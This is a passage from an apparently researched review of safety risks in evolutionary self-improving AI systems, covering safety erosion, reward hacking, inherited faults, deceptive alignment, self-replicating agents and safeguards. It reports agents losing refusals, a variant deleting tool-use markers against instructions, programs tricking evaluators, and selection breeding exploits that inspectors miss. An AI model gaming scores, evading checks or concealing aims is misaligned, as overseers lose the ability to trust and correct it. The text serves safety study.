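| Variants in the search | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 80 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% |

The search in the first row is about as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, and the one in the last row is close in size to Klarna's search with AlphaEvolve. An exploit that is rare among variants can therefore be almost certain to appear in a large search, and selection then makes it common. To be comparable, studies would have to report how many variants a search made, how many were checked, how many contained an exploit, and whether the variant finally chosen contained one.

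## Losing safety properties that the evaluator does not measure

A search can do damage even without reward hacking. It can produce a variant that really does the task better but has lost something its designers valued and never scored, such as its refusal to write malware. Gong and colleagues call this safety-property erosion. Forgetting under evolution strategies is a similar loss, but of an ability instead of a safeguard. Checking the task results more closely won't reveal the problem, because those results are correct. Developers have to test the property itself before and after the search.

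### A better coding workflow that refuses less

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on AFlow, a system that searches for good workflows. Each workflow is a short program that determines how often to call a language model and what to do with its answers. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and kept its weights fixed. The search started from a workflow that called the model once for an answer, and ran for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Shao and colleagues then gave the first and the best workflow 160 requests for malicious code from a separate benchmark, RedCode-Gen. They also tried adding a safety instruction to the best workflow.

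| | Starting workflow | Evolved workflow | Evolved workflow with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems solved | 81.6% | 93.3% | – |
| Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Harmful requests completed | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Of 160 requests, refusals fell from 58 to 9 and harmful completions rose from 87 to 133. The workflow also became better at ordinary programming, so these changes were not reward hacking.

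The evolved workflow asks the model for three independent solutions, and an "ensemble" step picks one. Although this looks harmless, Shao and colleagues found that the ensemble step could favour the more detailed answer even when it was more dangerous. In one case it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server instead of a simulation that only printed messages.

A refusal contains no code, so the selection step probably tends not to choose it. If the step chose a refusal only when all three attempts were refusals, and the attempts were independent, the workflow would refuse in 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of cases, which is close to the measured 5.6%. However, a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, which should have left more refusals than that. Other changes to the workflow may also have contributed.

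The safety prompt, which instructed the ensemble step to pay attention to safety, recovered only 12 of the 49 lost refusals and prevented only 9 of the 46 additional harmful completions.

The experiment has several limits. AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search rather than a genetic algorithm, although it also makes variants of earlier workflows, scores them and builds on the better ones. The model dates from 2024 and already completed more than half of the harmful requests before the search began. Shao and colleagues studied only one evolved workflow, and another search might have produced a workflow without an ensemble step.

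### Losses without a population

Self-improving agents that revise a single version, with no competing variants, can also lose safety properties. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B stored lessons from three rounds of software repair, and its refusal rate on the same 160 requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Models that trained themselves on problems they had generated also became less safe, although Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the training data they examined. A drop in safety after evolution therefore does not by itself show that selection caused it.

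Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents built on seven models a memory of lessons from harmless tasks, then tested them on harmful tasks. The share of harmful tasks the agents carried out rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to the lessons, which are mostly about how to finish a task and hardly ever about when to stop.

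On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests without memories and 51% with them. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, it carried out 38%, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the rise. Storing examples of refusals made the agents carry out fewer harmful requests, but they also refused harmless ones.

Several of these experiments tracked safety over time. Zhao and colleagues tested for harmful behaviour every 20 steps and found that it rose early and then levelled off, though it rose again in some runs of more than 800 steps. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-evolution, across three model families and two algorithms. Most of the fall came in the first 200 steps.

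These curves don't match the constant rate of loss assumed in simple calculations of how a trait disappears. If the loss is steep at first and then slows, projecting the early rate forward will overstate later losses. A short test can also miss a late failure. One simulated customer-service agent in the work by Shao and colleagues behaved safely for 50 rounds, then gave an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to please customers. That case is closer to reward hacking, because the refund itself earned the high rating.

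*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical assistants that could not. The study used three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. The assistants received feedback on whether they had completed a task but never on whether they had done so safely. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only if the user asked, when it should have removed them by default.

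The self-revising assistants completed 47.2% of the final tasks and behaved unsafely in 43.9%, while the frozen ones completed 35.7% and behaved unsafely in none. This safety gap is much too large to represent normal use, because the researchers had rewritten the tasks to find cases where only the self-revising assistant failed. Across all 3,435 attempts made during that process, the self-revising assistant failed in 32% and the frozen one in 24%, though these rates also come from a deliberate search for failures. The self-revising assistant alone failed in 514 cases and the frozen one alone in 242, so the revisions also prevented some failures.

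### A search with almost no loss

An unscored property doesn't always get worse. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for agents that write code, and tested both whether the code worked and whether it resisted a known attack. One method repeatedly rewrote the harness using only the first test. Other methods used both tests, and one of these, a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, combined the two results into one score. The table shows the change in the percentage of tasks with secure code, compared with the starting harness. The unfamiliar tasks are held-out tests that differ in kind from those used in the search.

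| Method and what it scored | SecRepoBench, search tasks | SecRepoBench, unfamiliar tasks | BaxBench, search tasks | BaxBench, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, working code only | +3.3 | −3.4 | +3.6 | −7.1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, both | +20.0 | 0.0 | +10.7 | +3.6 |
| Harmony Harness, both | +36.6 | +20.0 | +21.4 | +10.7 |

Each set contained only 28 or 30 tasks, so the changes in the first row amount to one or two tasks, averaged over three runs, which is too few to show whether selecting for working code helped or harmed security. Yu and colleagues observe that better harnesses often improved both functionality and security, which would explain why security did not collapse. By contrast, an agent that refuses a harmful request has not completed the task.

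Adding safety to the score may not be enough, because the search can fit a safety test as narrowly as any other test. As the second row shows, the Darwin Gödel Machine's security score rose 20 points on the SecRepoBench tasks it evolved on but did not rise on unfamiliar ones.

### One bad variant, an inherited fault and a changed selection rule

Gong and colleagues use a permission-check example to distinguish a single unsafe act from an inherited fault, which survives in later versions. If the system changes its own selection rule, for instance by dropping a security check, the effects can spread further because many new faults can then pass.

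Each claim needs different evidence. Finding the same fault in several descendants doesn't prove that they inherited it, since each may have acquired it separately. Researchers have to trace where it came from, then change or remove the source and test the descendants again. To find out whether selection favours unsafe variants, Gong and colleagues propose comparing the variants a search selects with all those it considered:

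selection-induced risk shift = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

Here rₖ is the measured risk of variant k, qₖ is its share of the proposals and pₖ is its share after selection. Suppose a search proposes two variants equally often, and one acts harmfully in 10% of tests and the other in 30%. Their average risk is 20%, so if the search always selects the second, the shift is +10 percentage points. The calculation requires safety tests on rejected variants, which many searches discard. Shao and colleagues compared the starting workflow with the winner, so they showed that the search had selected an unsafe variant, but not whether the rejected ones were safer.

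*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) finds that self-improving agents can complete a task unsafely and save the method as a reusable skill, which is one way an inherited fault can begin.

### Why failures persist and how agents recover

The most detailed measurements of inherited faults come from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (October 2026). Zhang, Wang and colleagues evolved small programs that decide whether an action is permitted, in tasks covering login sessions, file access, tool approval and user consent. Each evolutionary history began with a correct program, the founder. In each generation, a language model with fixed weights wrote two revisions, usually to make the program use fewer resources. A separate record of the programs' actions counted both unauthorised actions and permitted work that was left undone, so a program could not succeed by refusing everything.

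A program can save money by storing a user's permission and checking it again only when the user's access token changes. This approach passed all the initial tests. The researchers then introduced permissions that depend on another person's, which that person can withdraw without changing the user's token. A program that relied on the stored permission would keep acting after it had been withdrawn, while the founder, which checked every time, remained correct.

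In the first experiment, this change came after four generations and made 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to leave permitted work undone, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. With the new tests in place, ordinary editing soon repaired the unsafe programs. But when the search used old scores to choose which program to run, the unsafe ones stayed in use.

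Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test with the archive and selection code of two real systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 histories, an unsafe program remained the top choice through 100 iterations, although each of those archives contained a correct program that the search had already produced. The next table compares searches that kept the old scores with searches that rescored the archive, after 60 edits each.

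| Result across 48 histories | Old scores | Updated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the main tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the main tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on new combinations of events | 25 | 3 |

Safety also depended on which programs the search rechecked. In the first experiment, rechecking only the parents left 22 of the 72 final programs unsafe, while rechecking only the programs chosen to run left none unsafe on the main tests.

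Faults also persisted when the permissions had not changed. Many searches keep the current program if no revision passes the tests, which makes sense only if the current program still passes them. In 14 cases, the current program and both revisions failed. Keeping the current program in each case left an unsafe program running, while returning to the program the search started from restored safety.

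Recovery also depended on which program the model edited. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had already failed and gave the editors six generations to repair them. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when each edit started from the current program, compared with only one when each edit started from the founder. Stronger editors repaired more of the programs.

The user-consent tasks showed a similar difference over 12 generations. The search used only some of its tests at first and the full set from generation 4. By the end, 33.3% of lineages were safe when edits started from the current program, compared with 90.3% when they started from the founder. Faults appeared in similar numbers of lineages under both methods, so the gap came mainly from how many faults lasted. This is good evidence of inheritance, because changing only the parent changed how often faults survived. The effect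 was smaller for tool approval, and failures were rare for login sessions and file access.

Two methods ended with every program fully correct: running all the tests from the beginning, and returning to an earlier program that passed the current tests. Both still cut the cost of running the programs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests.

These remedies depended on conditions that many real searches lack: the founders were correct, the researchers had stated exactly which actions were allowed, and the tests could detect most violations. In the AFlow search, the starting workflow already wrote malicious code and the score did not measure refusals, so rescoring that archive on the same programming problems would not have helped.

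Zhang and colleagues showed that the selection rule affects how long a fault lasts, but they set the rules themselves. None of these experiments measured safety in a system that had rewritten its own selection rule. *Hyperagents* let agents rewrite theirs in a side experiment, but compared the results by task score. There is therefore experimental evidence for bad variants and inherited faults, but the danger from a system that weakens its own selection rule is still inferred from how such systems work.

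## Whether selection could produce AI systems with goals of their own

A program that relies on an outdated permission has inherited a fault, but it has no goal. It fails in the same way each time, and a developer who finds the fault can repair it. A system with a goal of its own would be harder to correct, because it could look for another way to reach that goal when people blocked the first. Researchers have put forward two arguments that selection could lead to something like this. One is that a search may find a system that is itself searching for something. The other is that AI systems may begin to copy themselves and compete without anyone choosing the winners.

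### A search that finds another searcher

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on a criterion represented inside it. A program that compares possible routes and takes the shortest is an optimiser. A bottle cap isn't, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did all the searching. Since the definition depends on how a system works inside, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system meets it.

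Planning helps with many tasks, so a search that selects on behaviour may find a system that plans. Such a system, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, chooses actions using its own aim rather than the fitness measure that the search uses to choose between systems. Nobody writes that aim, because the search simply keeps whichever one led to good scores under the conditions of selection. Once selection ends, only the aim guides the system's behaviour.

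"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things get the same score, so selection can't favour one over the other. If the door is blue and something else in the maze is red, the agent that looks for red things will navigate skilfully to the red object instead of the door.

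More varied tests help only if the two aims earn different scores on them. Suppose half of a population seeks doors and half seeks red things, and one maze in 20 has a blue door and a red object elsewhere. The red-seekers then score 0.95 on average, while the door-seekers score 1. If variants leave offspring in proportion to their scores, the red-seekers' share falls to about 7% after 50 generations. If every door is red, their share changes only by chance.

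Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about a system that understands how its developers score it. Such a system could score well in order to pursue a different aim, then change its behaviour once selection stopped. They call this deceptive alignment. A test with blue doors would not reveal this, because the system would go to the blue door during the test.

Evolutionary searches already produce optimisers in a narrow sense. Many of AlphaEvolve's programs run their own numerical searches, and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved agents that attempt a task several times and pick the best attempt. The aims of these programs and agents are written in readable code or prompts and end with the task. They can still differ from the fitness measure, as they did in the AFlow workflow that tended to pick the more detailed answer. Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with aims broad enough to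 guide behaviour in the wider world, and they say researchers understand very little about when training produces such aims.

### Human evolution as an example

Hubinger and colleagues also give an example from biology. Natural selection favours genes that spread, and it has given plants fixed responses that help their genes do so. Humans can plan, but they plan for things such as food, sex and company, and hardly anyone tries to make their own genes more common. The usual illustration of this mismatch is contraception, which lets people have sex without having children, even though the desire for sex evolved because it led to children. The paper presents the biological example as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch is possible.

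Other writers have used the example to predict that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable while their aims stop matching what people intended. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution did not shape minds the way AI training does. Evolution selects genes, which set up a brain that then learns for itself. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. When the person dies, nearly all of that learning disappears, and evolution has taken one small step. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that people will use.

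Pope argues that developers would repeat evolution's failure only if they built a learner whose own training signal ignored human aims, gave it about a billion times more optimisation than the process that selected it, and let it run unsupervised. Pope adds that modern humans have new brains that grew up in the modern environment, rather than ancient brains moved into it, so their behaviour doesn't show how a trained system responds to unfamiliar conditions.

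*The evolution argument sucks* (2026) argues that genes can hardly specify a brain that will want something as abstract as genetic success in every environment, so it is unsurprising that evolution failed to produce one. The equivalent in AI would be to choose only a network's architecture and training settings and expect the right aims to follow. The post accepts the weaker claim that a selected system can have aims other than maximising what it was selected for, but says direct evidence from today's models should replace the analogy with evolution.

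Another objection is that humans haven't failed by evolution's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that intelligence enormously increased human reproductive success. It argues that if mismatched aims usually ruined intelligent species, we would expect to find the remains of earlier civilisations that died out. One commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* replies that people have far more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, so whether they count as aligned is a matter of interpretation.

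In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers that something that happened once can still be evidence after we explain why it happened. The same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope replies in the comments on the *Response* that two processes can look alike but have such different causes that we can learn nothing useful about one from the other.

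Pope's objection seriously weakens forecasts that use human history to predict how quickly or how far AI aims will diverge. It doesn't affect the maze example, which requires only that two aims earn the same score during selection. Another commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* makes this point without mentioning biology, arguing that we can't tell from a low error how the system achieves it, so we can't use it to predict how the system will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

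### Which searches resemble human evolution

An evolution strategy that works on a language model's weights is less like human evolution than its name suggests. Like gradient descent, it changes the weights that developers will use, and the noisy copies it makes of the model learn nothing between updates. Pope's main objection therefore applies fully to it.

Agents that edit their own harness are a closer match to human evolution, because selection acts on instructions that guide a model instead of on the model itself. But an agent can write what it has learned directly into its child's code, whereas most of what a person learned was lost when they died, until culture preserved some of it. The model's frozen weights also limit how far the search can change the system's aims. The search can favour a harness that brings out a tendency the model already has, but it can't train a new one into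 the model. People could inspect an aim written into the harness, at least while the code remained short enough to follow.

The closest match to human evolution is a search for better ways of learning, such as ASI-Evolve's search for architectures or the *Hyperagents* task of designing a robot's reward. That reward plays much the same part as pleasure and pain. Suppose the search scores how high the robot jumps, but the evolved reward function rewards the robot for straightening its legs. The robot may learn to jump, but as a result of learning to straighten its legs.

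Even here, Pope's conditions are only partly met. People choose the tasks and can inspect the learners, and the ratio of learning inside each candidate to the search around it is far below a billion to one. Pope expects the imbalance to stay modest because nested learning wastes computation. One method spent 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop, but later researchers removed nearly all of that loop and got about the same performance. The comparison with human evolution would be stronger if developers used such searches to choose the rewards for large, general models and then relied on the results without studying what the models had learned.

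### Selection without a breeder

The owner of each of these searches sets its score. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider what might happen without such an owner. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, where whatever copies itself successfully becomes common.

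They also doubt that breeding is safe. Boudry's critical essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their main reason. Farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which have little effect on whether people can control them. Developers will probably breed AI systems for cognitive capacity, which would close "the very gap that enables human control".

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare failures easy to miss. If a system fails disastrously in one use out of 10,000, a thousand tests would have about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but a million uses would produce around 100 disasters.

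Imperfect attempts to remove self-copying systems could also select for those that are hardest to remove, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If a clean-up program deleted 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the copies of a rare variant that made up 0.1% of the population, the variant's share would rise to about 5% after one sweep and 71% after two. The total population would fall sharply, but if the survivors could multiply again, the new population would be much more resistant to the next clean-up.

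*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that ordinary competition is enough to start such selection. Companies and armed forces adopt whichever systems work best, and they reduce oversight because it slows them down. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law, so it will tend to do better. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems would probably be selfish, even if some developers built safe ones. This conclusion rests on the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

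*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" in a special sense, to describe traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, a system that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors has behaved selfishly, whatever it was trying to do. Hendrycks does expect successful agents to seek power and preserve themselves, but the selection argument can hold even if they do neither. Evidence that AI systems are selfish in this sense is therefore not evidence that they have acquired goals.

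### Two simulated competitions

Biologists have long studied what evolves when programs compete without a task to perform. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, a simulation from around 1990, small programs copied themselves inside a virtual computer, with occasional errors. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selective pressure was for rapid copying. Shorter programs take less time to copy, so the programs shrank. Some then began to run other programs' copying code, which let them become even shorter.

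*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that after these parasites appeared, some programs became immune to them and others exploited them in turn. Programs that cooperated evolved later. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, describe a different simulation in which short parasites appeared almost immediately. The other programs became shorter too, and evolved a way of slowing replication that reduced the parasites' advantage.

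In Tierra, exploitation evolved even though there was no evaluator to fool and no program had an aim. But Ray gave every program a place to run and the ability to copy itself. An AI agent outside a simulation would have to obtain computers, keep access to them and avoid deletion, and its copies would have to keep working. A language model also needs far more memory than a Tierra program of a few dozen instructions. Tierra therefore provides little evidence about how likely a population of such agents is to establish itself.

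In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection on language-model agents. Each market had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. Every round, they answered the same arithmetic problem and received 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other charged 1 unit per token and nothing for mistakes.

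Agents started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third, neutral condition, the program removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen prompts. The table shows averages over ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Tokens at start | Tokens at end |
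|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers. This happened because the model needs tokens to work through a problem, and agents that wrote less stayed in business longer. An agent writing the starting average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth. One successful prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. Accuracy tended to rise in the neutral condition, which rules out the rewriting itself as the cause.

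The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rules, so they could not have planned this. Pilgrim and colleagues showed that a market can spread a harmful trait that nobody priced, which supports part of Hendrycks's argument. They did not find, or look for, agents that wanted to survive. They used one model and one kind of problem. Real customers would often notice that nine answers in ten were wrong, so the result is most relevant to work that buyers can't easily check.

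### Who controls the copying

Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some leave more descendants than others, and the traits responsible are heritable. The table also lists copying as a separate condition.

| Condition | Darwin Gödel Machine | Simulated market | Tierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The search program chooses the parents | The researchers' program replaces bankrupt agents | Programs copy themselves |
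| Variation | Agents edit their own code | A language model rewrites prompts | Copying errors |
| Inheritance | Harness code | Prompt | Program instructions |
| Differential survival | Coding scores | Researchers' payment rules | Competition for memory and processor time |

All three meet Lewontin's conditions, but only Tierra's programs reproduced without a person or a separate program choosing which ones to copy. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that this difference matters more than whether a system meets the minimum definition. In their view, evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents begin to direct it. AI developers also borrow features from rival systems and sometimes redesign whole products, so the lines of descent become tangled and selection has less to act on.

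They compare present AI development to domestication. Dogs evolved under intense selection without becoming hostile to people, because breeders removed aggressive animals. Companies, customers and regulators likewise prefer obedient AI systems. Boudry considers the Darwin Gödel Machine a clear case of domestication, since people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce.

Müller and colleagues answer that control is not so centralised, because anyone can copy and modify a model with downloadable weights, and users may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with many breeders instead of one, and that their different preferences make it less likely that all systems will evolve in the same direction. This is a reasonable point about a general drive for power, but it is less reassuring about a trait that many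 buyers reward without noticing, such as the habit of giving quick, unreliable answers.

Boudry also doubts that greater intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is poor evidence about agents that can write code and use the internet.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving people because doing so doesn't affect whether it is copied. This is much less true in an evolutionary search, where scores help determine which agents become parents. One Darwin Gödel Machine variant earned a perfect score by removing the tool-use markers. Deception can spread this way without the agent wanting to deceive.

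In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Evolution would also require the copies to vary, pass on their differences and survive at different rates over many generations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking agent systems for these properties together with access to outside resources such as browsers and cloud computers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can't start their own lineages, and they run in a sandbox.

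The forecasts also assume faster evolution than present systems achieve. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to run 80 iterations, a pace that would give roughly 170,000 in 80 years. Copying code takes almost no time, but testing whether the modified copy is better can take hours. Faster hardware would help, and systems competing in the real world would not have to wait for benchmark results.

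Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing freely in the wild would be dangerous, and Boudry supports banning their release. They disagree about how soon this could happen and how bad it would be. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. But Boudry and Friederich themselves note that most computer viruses don't mutate, so that record is mainly evidence that people can contain programs that copy themselves without evolving.

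## Safeguards for evolutionary self-improvement

As long as a search has an owner, the owner can intervene at every step of the loop by deciding what the variants may edit, how the evaluator scores them, which of them become parents and what happens to the winner. Researchers have tried safeguards at each of these steps, and each safeguard can fail in its own way.

### Keeping the checks out of reach

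Limits on what an agent may change have to be enforced by software that its variants can't edit, because an agent can ignore instructions. One Darwin Gödel Machine variant removed the markers that recorded its tool use, despite an explicit instruction not to. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that may propose new skills but may not modify security tests or expand its own permissions.

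In Xu's search for better harnesses, the agent may rewrite any file in its harness but not the fixed layer underneath, which calls the model, executes commands and records the whole run. After each edit, an outside program checks that the agent changed nothing else, stayed within its limit on new lines, and produced a harness that can complete a task with a stand-in for the language model. If the edit fails any check, the old version stays in place. In the evaluations, the reference answers and grading tests enter the environment only after the agent has finished, so it can't read or alter them while working.

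Variants can still get false scores from a protected evaluator through the output it reads. AlphaEvolve can't edit its users' evaluation code, but one mathematician quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. An evaluator that measured the length of such a list would run the variant's own code. The evaluator can avoid this by running each variant as a separate process and accepting only plain numbers or text.

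Protecting an evaluator also preserves its mistakes, so developers need a safe way to change it. Gong and colleagues recommend leaving approval of such changes to an authority that the changes can't modify or replace. They add that a second checker provides little independence if it misses the same errors as the first.

The machine in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* can rewrite itself without outside approval. It can change even its own utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. This rules out gradual drift, but it also means that a mistake in the original utility function would determine which corrections the machine accepts.

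### Scoring variants more reliably

The simplest protection against lucky scores is to score each variant several times and take the average. If a single score has a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of four scores has a standard deviation of 2, and the average of 16 has one of 1. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as much computation. When Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to develop probes for detecting cyberattack requests, they trained each design from several random starts. They also tried simulating the search, with random improvements and random measurement noise, to judge whether reducing the noise further was worth the extra computation.

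Repetition can't correct a score that leaves something out. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend also tracking metrics that the search does not optimise. The score in their own search, for example, left out jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past a model's defences.

| Probe design | Overall test error | Jailbreak attacks missed | Attacks missed in very long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
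| Starting design | 3.53% | 2.4% | 87.9% |
| Early evolved design | 2.87% | 42.3% | 7.8% |
| Final evolved design | 2.53% | 11.3% | 4.8% |

Evolution produced probes with much lower overall error, but they were much worse at catching known jailbreaks. The overall error includes jailbreaks, but it weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Anyone tracking only the overall error would have seen steady progress. The comparison uses one trained probe per design, so chance may explain part of the differences.

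A held-out metric stays independent only while nobody uses it to guide changes to the system. Kramár and colleagues usually began with a small run, looked at the held-out metrics, worked out why they lagged behind the optimised ones, then started a larger run. Each correction used the held-out results, so the researchers were slowly selecting on them too. A final test therefore needs tasks that have played no part in these decisions. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept such tasks from the agents until the end. They note that this prevents test answers from leaking but doesn't stop agents from gaming the score used during the search.

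Short trial runs catch many faults with little computation. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve often ran a short experiment, watched for exploits and restarted a corrected version before starting a search lasting several days. The automatic scan for known weaknesses caught common exploits in advance, but new ones still appeared regularly during the searches. Trials are especially likely to miss rare exploits. If one variant in 1,000 contains an exploit, a trial of 50 variants has about a 5% chance of producing one, while a full run of 2,500 has a 92% chance.

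### Penalties and outright rejection

Once developers can measure a safety violation, for example by counting the actions an agent takes without permission across 100 tasks, they can subtract a penalty for it from the score or reject any variant that commits one.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Unauthorised actions | Score with a penalty of 5 each | Score with a penalty of 15 each | Score with outright rejection |
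|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 82 | 1 | 77 | 67 | Rejected |
| C | 95 | 4 | 75 | 35 | Rejected |

With a penalty of 5, the search selects B, because its 12 extra solved tasks outweigh the penalty for one violation. With a penalty of 15, the search selects A until a later agent solves 90 tasks with one violation and scores 75. A sufficiently capable agent can solve enough extra tasks to offset a penalty, whereas outright rejection excludes any agent with a violation, however many tasks it solves.

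Rejecting every variant that breaks a rule has two weaknesses. It gives the search no direction when all the variants break the rule, since a variant with one violation is rejected just like a variant with 50. It also depends on the tests revealing the violation. An agent that acts without permission in 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of not doing so in any of 100 tests.

Developers can use a penalty to guide the search and an absolute limit to decide which variants to adopt. Some AlphaEvolve users did something similar for mathematical constraints. In one exchange, the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for incomplete constructions, so that the search could pass through them while still preferring complete ones. Users also added separate measures to find the best score with no violations. Incomplete constructions are harmless, but with agents that can delete files or send messages, this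 approach is safe only if the variants that break the rules never leave a sandbox.

### Barring exploits from becoming parents

Some exploits are easier to recognise in the code than in the score. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe Vesper, a search system that inspects every candidate. A coding agent edits a separate copy of the parent program, and the evaluator scores the result. A second agent reads the new code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents.

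Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles of any size into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.6358. Each run had 40 million tokens, and the cheaper model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, did all the inspecting. The table gives the average number of programs and flags over two runs, and the best valid score from either.

| Model writing the programs | Inspection | Programs | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score |
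|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 26 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Without inspection, the stronger model's highest raw score was over 10 billion, which is impossible. Ishibashi and colleagues afterwards discarded every score above 3. The stronger model's best valid scores in the table are the same with and without inspection, although they say that inspection improved its search. In another pair of runs, in which the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts, the score was slightly lower with inspection (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). The inspected searches also produced fewer programs, because inspection used part of the budget.

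Vesper kept the programs it flagged out of the lineage, which matters more on problems where nobody knows which scores are impossible. A score cap of 3 would not have caught an exploit that scored 2.64. But Ishibashi and colleagues give no error rates for the inspecting agent, so it is unclear how many legitimate programs it rejected or how many exploits it missed. The missing error rates also affect their conclusion that more capable models produce more exploits, which rests on two models and one task. The model with no flagged exploits was inspected by another copy of itself.

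### How selection can breed variants that avoid detection

An inspection that bars variants from breeding is also a form of selection, and it favours exploits that the inspector misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variants carry exploits, of which 90 are obvious and 10 are hard to recognise. The inspector removes the 90 variants with obvious exploits, leaving 910 variants, 10 of which carry exploits. If the exploits double fitness and offspring inherit them, the ratio of variants with exploits to variants without them doubles each generation. After seven generations it is 1,280 to 900, and 59% of the population carries an exploit that the inspector can't see.

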